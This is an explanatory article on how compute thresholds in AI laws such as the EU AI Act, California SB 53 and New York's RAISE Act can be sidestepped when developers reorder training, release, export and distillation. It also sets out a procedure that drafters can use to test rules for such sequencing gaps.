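# How reordering training, transfer and deployment can defeat thresholds in AI regulation, and how to draft against it

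## Threshold rules and why the order of steps matters

A threshold rule in AI regulation imposes duties on a model's developer only once a measured quantity passes a set level. The quantity is most often training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that chips carry out while a model learns. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. Other rules depend on a test result, or on the export or release of a model.

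Every such rule also has a trigger, the event that makes the duty apply. Developers build models in stages and have some freedom over the order. By reordering the stages, a developer can sometimes produce the same model without ever triggering the duty. A flaw in a rule that allows this is a sequencing gap. Tax lawyers and merger authorities have dealt with similar gaps for decades, but these gaps have only begun to arise in AI law.

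### The life of a model

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, divides the life of a model into development and deployment. Development starts with pre-training, a long run in which the model gains general knowledge from a very large and varied body of data. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and the weights shift towards producing the kind that score well. According to the article, post-training uses far less compute than pre-training. That was a fair description of models up to about 2024, but reinforcement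 learning has since taken a larger share of the compute.

The remaining steps have no fixed order. Developers test a model during training, after it, or both. Once working weights exist, the company's own staff can use them, perhaps for months before any outsider does. The company can also copy the weights to a data centre abroad or license them to another firm, which may then train them further. Developers usually release a model either by hosting it as a service, where customers send requests and the developer keeps the weights, or by publishing the weights. Training often continues after release, and an improved version then replaces the old one.

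### Why lawmakers count compute

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Nobody can measure that ability before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and open to dispute. Compute is easier to measure. All training requires it, and it is a single number that a developer can estimate before a run begins and an authority can, in principle, check afterwards. The largest training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. The argument for using compute, which the journal article sets out in full, also depends on the fact that more compute tends to produce a more able model.

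The evidence for that link is good but uneven. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to compute, data and model size, show that error falls smoothly as compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers will show a jump even when the model improved steadily. The article responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, as in counting a self-driving car's crashes. This dispute matters little for drafting a threshold, because on either view a FLOP count is a rough guide to a model's general ability and a much weaker guide to whether it has a particular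 dangerous skill.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve. The article cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget about every nine months. At that pace, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP when a bill was drafted would need only about 10^25 two and a half years later. Fine-tuning is a separate problem because it can add considerable ability with little compute, so a late step may matter more than its share of the total compute suggests. The article concludes that a compute threshold should work as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the number.

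Its claim that compute is verifiable also needs a caveat, because a verifiable figure is of limited use until somebody has the staff and access to check it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), The Future Society and other civil society groups object that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for compute.

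### Quantity, moment and person

Every threshold rule specifies a quantity, when it is measured, and who owes the duty. Sequencing gaps come mostly from the last two, though public debate tends to focus on the quantity.

The AI Act's heavier duties depend on a model's cumulative training compute, which is the sum over all the stages that the law includes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. According to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The FAQ defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means, roughly, first supply in the Union.

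Two California measures show how much the timing of a duty matters, because both use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown in place before they began the initial training of a covered model. Its successor, SB 53, requires a public transparency report before the developer deploys the model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If a company trains a covered model and keeps it in-house permanently, SB 1047 would have applied before training began. Under SB 53 the company owes no transparency report, although a large developer must still cover the risks of internal use in a yearly safety framework.

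Laws also differ in whom they cover. SB 53 binds anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, and adds duties for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the bill stood in autumn 2025, instead covered developers that had spent $100 million on compute. The two tests would give different results for a rich company with one modest model and for a young company with one enormous model.

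A hypothetical statute requires anyone releasing a model for the first time to publish a safety assessment beforehand if training has taken more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer plans 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

- If it pre-trains, post-trains and then releases, the count on release day is 1.1 × 10^26, and it owes the assessment.
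- If it pre-trains, releases, and then post-trains and swaps the improved weights in, the count on release day is 9 × 10^25. It owes nothing that day, and nothing later, because the statute looks only at the first release.

A few months later, customers in both cases are using identical weights, produced by the same developer with the same amount of training. Only the time of measurement has changed, from after the last stage of training to before it. If the developer had sold the model between the two stages, a different company would have carried out the last stage, and each company might have counted only its own part of the training.

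Real statutes are less crude than this. SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning together with that used in initial training, and the AI Act also adds up compute across stages. How much of the gap either law leaves open depends on exactly how it counts compute and what it treats as a release.

### Planning, engineering and evasion

A developer may release a product first and train it further later for reasons unrelated to the law. For example, the product may be ready, and the engineers may want to learn from real users before the next round of training. Ordinary engineering of this kind can fall outside a rule by accident, but lawmakers sometimes exclude it on purpose. The Commission, for instance, says that most fine-tuning and minor modifications should not make whoever does them a provider with a provider's duties.

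Another developer reads the statute, sees that releasing early would let it avoid an assessment, and schedules the release accordingly, keeping accurate records throughout. This planning is lawful even if its main purpose is to avoid the assessment, unless the statute has an anti-avoidance clause, a provision that disregards steps taken mainly to escape a duty.

Deliberate evasion is different in kind because the duty applies and the developer hides the facts that make it apply. For example, the developer finishes post-training before release and then backdates its logs, or reports a lower count than the true one.

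A legislature can bring planned and accidental cases inside a rule by wording it better, if it wants them there, but better wording does not prevent false logs. Those call for records, inspections and penalties. A legislature that mistakes planning for cheating will raise fines when it needs a better definition of release. Spreading one run over many sites at the same time is a different problem, because regulators have to detect the simultaneous work and add it up, and the order of the work doesn't matter.

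### The main instruments

Compute thresholds have a short and rather unstable history. The first to take effect, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Trigger | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Placing on the Union market | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
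| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Meeting the threshold, or knowledge that the model will meet it | Same dates; no sign of a change to the figure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Deployment, for the transparency report | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Deployment | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Developing such a model, or intending to | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
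| California SB 1047 | 10^26, with a minimum training cost | Start of initial training | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Export of the weights of unpublished models | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025, before companies had to comply |

Five of these seven rows share the figure 10^26, but they would have applied to the same model at four different points: when the developer made its plans, at the start of training, at export and at deployment. Comparisons of the laws by their figures don't show these differences in timing.

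The two European thresholds serve different purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts, use the 10^23 threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. That figure corresponds roughly to a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. To qualify, the model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions for narrow models above the threshold and versatile models below it. The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole Union market.

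The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have not been postponed, although much commentary in 2026 described the Act as postponed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, delays the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that it does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

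New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on terms that called for amendments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the legal news site Mondaq, gives the Act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315, and drafters can check its terms and status in the General Assembly's record.

### Whether to move the 10^25 line

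Of the figures in the table, the EU's 10^25 is under the most pressure to change. Article 51(3) of the Act, in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must do this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that changes details of a law without reopening the whole. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change.

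By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

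The figure does not seem to have changed since. Uuk's newsletter account of the 18 November 2026 session of the AI Board, where the member states meet the Commission, mentions no decision on it. That is weak evidence, so it is worth checking the figure in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page before relying on it.

Whether the threshold should be higher or lower than 10^25 FLOP depends on its purpose. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that relative test, a fixed figure becomes outdated as the leading models improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The 10^25 threshold now covers models well behind the leading ones. But if the concern is what a model can do to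 people, regardless of how it compares with its rivals, progress in algorithms supports a lower figure, because 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. The Act's wording favours the relative test, and so a higher threshold, but the risk-based case for a lower one remains.

Two provisions limit the harm from setting the threshold too high or too low. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Industry lobbyists have asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26. For models between the current figure and the new one, the Commission would then have to find the model and make the case for designating it, whereas now the provider must notify the Commission and make any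 case against designation.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold in between. Companies would have to guess less than they do now, but they would also know the review date in advance and could time a release around it. A review calendar therefore needs a rule for models already in training when the threshold changes.

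A new threshold figure would not close a sequencing gap. The power in Article 51(3) covers the thresholds and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement them, but not when the Act measures compute or who owes the duty. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to change either of those.

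## How to test a rule against a change of order

A drafter can test a rule for sequencing gaps on paper before it takes effect. The drafter keeps the finished model the same, changes the order of the steps that produce it, and checks whether the duties change.

1. List the triggers, including any that sit in definitions and exemptions.
2. List the steps that a developer takes, from the first training run to the last transfer of weights.
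3. For each trigger, note what the rule measures, on what date, and who owes the duty.
4. Rearrange the steps. Swap them, split one in two, or give one to another company or country.
5. Compare the duties that result for the same final model in the same hands.
6. For each difference, ask whether the purpose of the rule explains it.

The list of steps should come from people who build models, because a rule's wording often assumes a tidier process than the real one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined European and American frameworks and found that rules written for a develop-then-deploy sequence work poorly for systems that do useful work while still in training. A company may go from experimenting with a model in-house to relying on it daily without any moment that counts as deployment. If a drafter can't put a date on the event that triggers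 a duty, that event may never happen.

It also helps to write down the rule's purpose before reordering the steps, because it is easy to invent a justification for a difference after finding it. Some purposes are on record. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, it said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Given that aim, there is plainly a gap if a duty disappears when the data centre moves across a border.

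### How many orders to try

Six steps (pre-train, post-train, test, use internally, release, export) have 720 possible orders. Pre-training has to come first, which leaves 120, still too many to work through by hand.

Software testers have a way of cutting the number. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US standards agency, reviews of failure reports found that order-related failures generally depended on whether one event had happened before another, even if other events came between them. Two sequences are enough to cover every pair, one in any order and the other in reverse. For the five steps after pre-training, a drafter could try:

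- post-train, test, use internally, release, export
- export, release, use internally, test, post-train

No developer would plan the whole reversed sequence, but it includes release before testing and export before post-training, both of which could happen. By NIST's count, covering every order of any three of five events takes eight sequences. The evidence comes from software and machinery, not statutes, but a duty to do one thing "before" another has the same form as the failures in those reports, so pairs are a sensible place to start. Reordering alone doesn't show what happens when another company performs a step, or performs it abroad, so the drafter has to vary those separately.

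Researchers have tried to automate this kind of search for tax law. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that runs simulations on rules written as formal code, and it exposed loopholes in one case study. The main obstacle was translating legal text into code, which even the larger language models did not do well enough. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) gave three leading models of the time the texts, goals and steps of past tax schemes. None of them produced workable strategies consistently, although an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, did produce a new one. Today's models are considerably stronger, so these results probably understate how much one could help a drafter. A person still has to check each scheme against the text and decide whether it matters.

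### An invented rule and five orders

Suppose a legislature is considering this sentence:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test it before release and needs a licence to export its weights.

Release and export trigger the duties. Both duties depend on the number of operations used in training, but the sentence gives no date for counting those operations. Both fall on "a developer that trains", so a company that only releases or exports a model has neither duty.

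In this comparison, "release" means letting anyone outside the company use the model, and "export" means sending weights to a recipient abroad. The count on any day includes all training up to that day. The developer hosts its model and keeps the weights unless a step in the order changes that.

| Order | Test before release? | Licence to export the weights? | Wording responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
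| 1. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, then release | Yes | Yes, if the developer ever exports them | None; this is the case the sentence was written for |
| 2. Train with 9 × 10^25, release, then add 3 × 10^25 | No | No for the weights as first released; yes for the final weights | "before release" |
| 3. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, use only internally, distil a 2 × 10^25 model and release that | No, for either model | Yes for the large model; no for the small one | "test it before release" |
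| 4. A subsidiary trains abroad with 1.2 × 10^26; the parent brings the weights in and releases the model | No | No | "A developer that trains"; "export" |
| 5. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, publish the weights, then send them to a foreign partner | Yes, before publication | Yes on this text alone; no if other law exempts published material | "export", with nothing about publication |

Releasing the model three-quarters of the way through its training avoids the test, much as early release did under the earlier hypothetical statute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a similar case. A developer that wants to improve on a model below the threshold can train a new one from scratch and come under the rule, or train the old one further and perhaps stay outside it. The paper discusses the US executive order of 2023, which did not state whether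 fine-tuning counted. One fix it describes is to call the threshold "cumulative", as the EU's AI Act does.

In the invented rule, that word would prevent counting each run separately, but it would not restore the test. The total passes 10^26 a third of the way through the developer's extra training. From then on, exporting the weights needs a licence, but the duty to test is still tied to the earlier release, unless swapping in the improved weights counts as a new release.

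In the distillation case, the problem is that "it" refers only to the model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must test that model but never releases it. The released model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the rule does not require a test of that model.

It is harder to decide whether the small model should face a test, because it is not the same model as the large one. The fair comparison is with a model of equal ability trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos present data in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. By that figure, matching the small model without a teacher would take about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. But they recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, which would raise the figure to 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold. The tenfold saving is based on examples such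 as Orca, which learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A student trained with a tenth of its teacher's compute isn't necessarily as good, so the 60% figure is the better guide here, although it comes from experiments published in 2023. The clearer problem with this order is that the company's own staff can use the large model for years without anyone having to test it.

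Under the rule, a company must run the test only if it both trains and releases the model. If a subsidiary trains the model abroad and its parent releases it, neither has to run the test. If one company did both, the answer would depend on whether a court applied the rule to training outside the country, which the text doesn't address. The licence requirement doesn't apply, because bringing weights into the country is not an export.

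American export law has tried to regulate AI training abroad in two ways. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule extended to weights produced abroad on hardware under US control. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule that formally rescinded that rule, instead restricts chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other places. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on weights no longer exists.

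If the developer publishes first, it has to test the model, and the rule, read literally, also requires a licence to send the weights to its partner. But the partner can download them instead. If posting a file publicly is not an export to anyone in particular, the developer has delivered the weights without a licence. It would have needed a licence to send them privately a week before publishing, even though the same people would have had the same file by the end of that week.

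### Differences that have a reason

A drafter who treats every difference in the table as a gap will write a worse rule. For example, the table shows no licence requirement once the weights are published. Requiring one would add paperwork without protecting anything, because a licence cannot keep a file from a foreign partner when anybody can download it. If the legislature is worried about foreign access, it has to decide whether developers may publish such weights at all. The invented rule doesn't address that, because it requires a test before publication but does not require the model to pass.

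Whether a rule should exempt internal use depends on its purpose. If the legislature only wants to protect customers, it has good reason to leave a model untested until customers can reach it. If it is also concerned about theft, misuse by staff or loss of human control, the exemption is hard to defend, and a drafter should count the untested internal model as a gap. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change code and launch training runs. They also note that California's SB 53 names loss of control among its concerns.

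Later training needs more careful drafting. Requiring a fresh test after any further training would remove the advantage of releasing early, but it would also cover small adjustments and so catch far too many people. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and that by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute originally used to train the model. The extra 3 × 10^25 in the invented example is a third of the original 9 × 10^25, so it would count. A routine adjustment of 9 × 10^23, or 1%, would not. The right percentage is debatable, but there is a reason to draw some line of this kind and to set different duties on either side of it.

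### Gaps that need two rules

Testing rules one at a time can also miss gaps. Read alone, the invented rule requires a licence to send published weights abroad. But many export laws have a general exemption for public information, which a drafter who tests only the new sentence won't see. Under the US regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), most unclassified software falls outside export control once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Exceptions include certain files posted online that a machine can readily use to make a gun. The licensing rule and the exemption are each reasonable, but together they let a developer avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights first.

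The last step of the procedure relies on the usual explanation for loopholes, which is that a rule's wording covers slightly more or less than its purpose requires. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), the legal scholar Leo Katz rejected that explanation for most loopholes. He compared them instead to agenda manipulation, in which whoever sets the order of votes can change the result without breaking any voting rule.

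Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, formalize the idea by modeling a legal system as a function that takes the set of options open to a person and returns the legal ones. Someone can manipulate the system "by expansion" if adding an option makes another, previously illegal option legal. Someone can manipulate it "by contraction" if removing options makes an illegal one legal while at least one option that was already legal remains. For example, killing an attacker is illegal if the victim can escape but legal once escape is impossible.

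Their example of expansion uses land law. An owner fraudulently sells the same plot to three buyers, here called Anna, Ben and Carla. Anna buys first but doesn't record her purchase. Ben records his, though he knew about Anna. Carla records hers later, without knowing about Anna. A buyer who records first normally wins, but not against an earlier buyer he knew about. So Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Carla, and Carla beats Anna. Suppose the law gives the land to Anna when all three are in court. She can then turn a losing case against Carla into a winning one by bringing in Ben, even though neither rule is badly drafted and no one has lied in court.

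Katz and Sandroni then prove what they call the interaction theorem. Suppose there are at least three options and two legal doctrines, each of which is safe from manipulation on its own. If a method of combining doctrines follows them wherever all those that apply agree, it can't guarantee a result that is safe from both kinds of manipulation. The theorem doesn't show that any particular pair of rules has a gap, so a drafter still has to check the new rule against the existing ones.

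The usual explanation and Katz's both partly apply to AI rules. The early release in the table is an ordinary mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose, which better wording can fix. The publication case fits Katz's account better, because each rule does what its drafters wanted. In such cases, asking about the purpose of "the rule" may not be enough, because the two rules have different purposes and the legislature may never have decided which comes first.

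Two duties within one sentence can interact in the same way. Suppose the developer trains a model at home with 9 × 10^25 operations and sends the weights to a foreign subsidiary. It needs no licence for the transfer because the model is below the threshold. The subsidiary trains the model with another 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer then brings the weights back and releases the model. Neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading neither the licence nor the test applies to the finished model. The order of export, further training and release appears in neither of the two sequences that cover every pair, so a drafter would find it only by trying orders of three steps and also changing who does the training.

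Drafters need to run the test again after any repair to the wording. Katz and Sandroni show that a rule against a manoeuvre at one stage creates a reason to carry it out earlier. Bankruptcy law can undo transfers that a debtor makes to favoured creditors shortly before failing, so a careful debtor makes them well in advance. If a legislature counted any training done within a year after release, a developer could wait thirteen months before training the model further.

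They prove that a law is safe from this kind of evasion only if it treats an act as legal or illegal regardless of the alternatives and of how the situation came about. Under such a law for AI, the duty to test would depend only on the finished model. A hospital that made a small change to a published model and shared the result with a neighbouring clinic would have to run the same test as the company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the original.

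## Compute thresholds when one developer trains in stages

A developer may stop and restart a model's training many times between the first run and the last update. A compute threshold therefore works only if the law specifies which computation counts toward the total and whether the total keeps growing after release. The EU has the most detailed rules, though most are in guidance rather than in the AI Act itself. California's law addresses the issue in one sentence, which other American lawmakers have since copied.

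### The EU's running total

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article sets no end date for this total, but Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, appears to set one by including computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", for example through pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

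If the count stops at deployment, a provider can release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2 × 10^24 afterwards and remain below the threshold, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this by defining "model" broadly. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The extra 2 × 10^24 therefore counts towards the threshold. Other rules apply when a different company does the later development.

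The Commission's reading is probably right. A total that "includes" computation before deployment can also include computation after it, and a recital can't override the article it explains. But only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If the Parliament and the Council amend the Act, they could remove the doubt by adding "before or after placing on the market" to Article 51(2).

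Treating every version as one model may also delay compliance for retrained models. Providers of models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply, and the Commission applies that extension to a model's entire lifecycle. A provider that heavily retrains an old model can therefore argue that it keeps the later deadline, even though a competitor with a new model of the same size does not get one.

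### Notification before and during training

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will, whichever comes first, regardless of when the model is released. Since developers allocate computing resources before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before pre-training starts (paragraph 31). If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider must monitor its actual and expected compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" and notify later if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

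If the provider in the example plans both stages from the outset, its compute estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify before training starts or shortly afterwards. If it plans only the first stage and decides on the second a year after release, the two weeks for notification start when it makes that decision, and the heavier duties follow. Early release therefore only postpones those duties, and in the meantime the public uses a model that is below the threshold.

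The difficult case is a company that approves compute one stage at a time, when everyone involved expects the second stage but nobody has approved it yet. The guidelines cover this case because their test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. The Act's phrase, "it becomes known", is narrower, and a provider could argue that expecting something isn't the same as knowing it. Chip reservations and budgets would then be the best evidence of what the company knew.

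A provider gains little by notifying late. If it fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine, and the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A provider also cannot carry over an exemption from a weak early version to a much stronger one. The duties apply until the Commission accepts the provider's argument that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

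### What goes into the total

The annex to the guidelines sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The details matter for staged training because whether a computation counts can depend on what the developer does with the result.

Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generates, is the best example. If the data is private, the provider counts the computation spent on generating it, including samples it discards. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the provider need not count that computation, because synthetic text on the web may be indistinguishable from other text there.

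That reason makes sense for text that others generated, but not for a provider's own output, which the provider can identify from its logs. The exemption doesn't distinguish between the two. As worded, it lets a provider that publishes its synthetic data and then trains on it leave out the compute used to generate that data, while a provider that trains first and publishes later must count that compute when it trains. This sequencing gap is small, and the Commission could close it by limiting the exemption to data that someone else generated.

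Computation can also be added to the count after it takes place. Answering a customer's question is not training. But if the provider later trains on its model's answers and keeps them private, they look very much like private synthetic data, and the computation used to produce them would enter the total months afterward. It is unclear whether the Commission intends this. A provider that wants to know its total would have to decide early which logs it may train on.

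Only some discarded work counts toward the total. Failed experiments don't count if the only benefit is what the staff learned from them, and neither does exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. But if a developer abandons a run and later uses the saved weights as the starting point for another, the computation behind those weights counts. Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, don't count. Nor does the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

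To arrive at a figure, a provider can use its hardware records or the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. For many language models, the design method is simpler:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the number of weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If training happens in stages, the provider adds up the compute for each stage. The formula assumes that the model learns from every token it processes, so for reinforcement learning the provider has to add the compute used to generate samples, many of which the model may never train on.

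The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way in the reported estimate, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. An estimate made before training needs some tolerance, but the provider has records once the run is over, and a drafter could reasonably require a tighter figure then.

### Copying weights and copying answers

The guidelines are least clear about distillation. Under the annex, if a provider builds a new model by merging an old model's weights or starting from them, the new total includes the old model's training compute. If the provider instead distills the old model, by training the new one on the old one's outputs, it may leave out the old model's training compute. The provider counts the compute used to train the new model and, if the outputs are private, the compute used to generate them.

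Paragraph 23 suggests the opposite. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and treats all of a provider's later development as part of the same model. On that reading, a distilled model is a later stage of its teacher model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly counts both the original model's compute and the compute used for distillation in the basic test for a general-purpose model.

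One way to reconcile the two passages is to use the annex to calculate compute and paragraph 23 to determine continuing duties. A small model distilled from a systemic-risk model on the market would then also be classed as a systemic-risk model, regardless of its own compute total. That result is sensible, but the guidelines don't state it explicitly, and a provider reading only the annex would conclude the opposite.

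This has become a practical problem because distillation is no longer used only to make small models. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a method that spread among leading developers in 2026. A developer trains several specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trains one general model to match the relevant specialist on each of the general model's own attempts. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists as teachers. The survey says developers use the method for engineering reasons, because reinforcement learning on many subjects in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others, and because separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

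Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

- If it then spends 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning in that model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold.
- If it spends the same 3 × 10^24 on ten specialist copies and another 5 × 10^23 on distilling them into one model, it has used more compute overall. But on the annex's wording it can omit the specialists' extra training, and its total is 8.5 × 10^24.

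The developer may choose the second method without considering the threshold. The European Commission has said its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. This exclusion should be among the first it removes, at least where the same provider trained both teacher and student for the same product.

### Counting rules in the United States

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the enacted text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, that total includes "computing for" the first training run and also counts "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. "Subsequent" has no cut-off at release, so California avoids the doubt that recital 111 creates in the EU.

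If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trains it with another 2 × 10^25, it becomes a frontier model partway through the second stage. The Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. The first release was therefore not a deployment, and the duty to publish a transparency report is most naturally read as applying when the developer releases the improved weights. The developer would have only a weak argument that its customers already had the model, because the version they had was not yet a frontier model.

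The Act also counts computing power that a developer plans to use. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that has begun a run and plans to pass 10^26 in a later stage is therefore covered from the beginning. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require the developer to give notice of that plan, so outsiders may not learn of it until the developer publishes something.

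The clause is less useful for computation outside the training runs, because it doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. The compute used to generate a private dataset counts toward the EU threshold, but it would count toward California's only if a court treated it as part of "computing for" training. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but that amendments in March 2026 replaced that language with California's. Illinois' SB 315 also matches California's language, so the New York and Illinois measures have the same gaps as California's.

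The sentence may change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the yearly review of these definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. It can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot make them itself.

A federal bill shows how easily errors can enter a copied clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as it stood in July, follows California's method of counting compute but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition suits a duty to publish a new report, but it is poorly suited to deciding which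 computation to count. A long period of additional pre-training inside the company changes nothing about deployment, so a developer could argue that it counts only if it qualifies as fine-tuning. The bill also drops "intends to use", and it lets the official in charge raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

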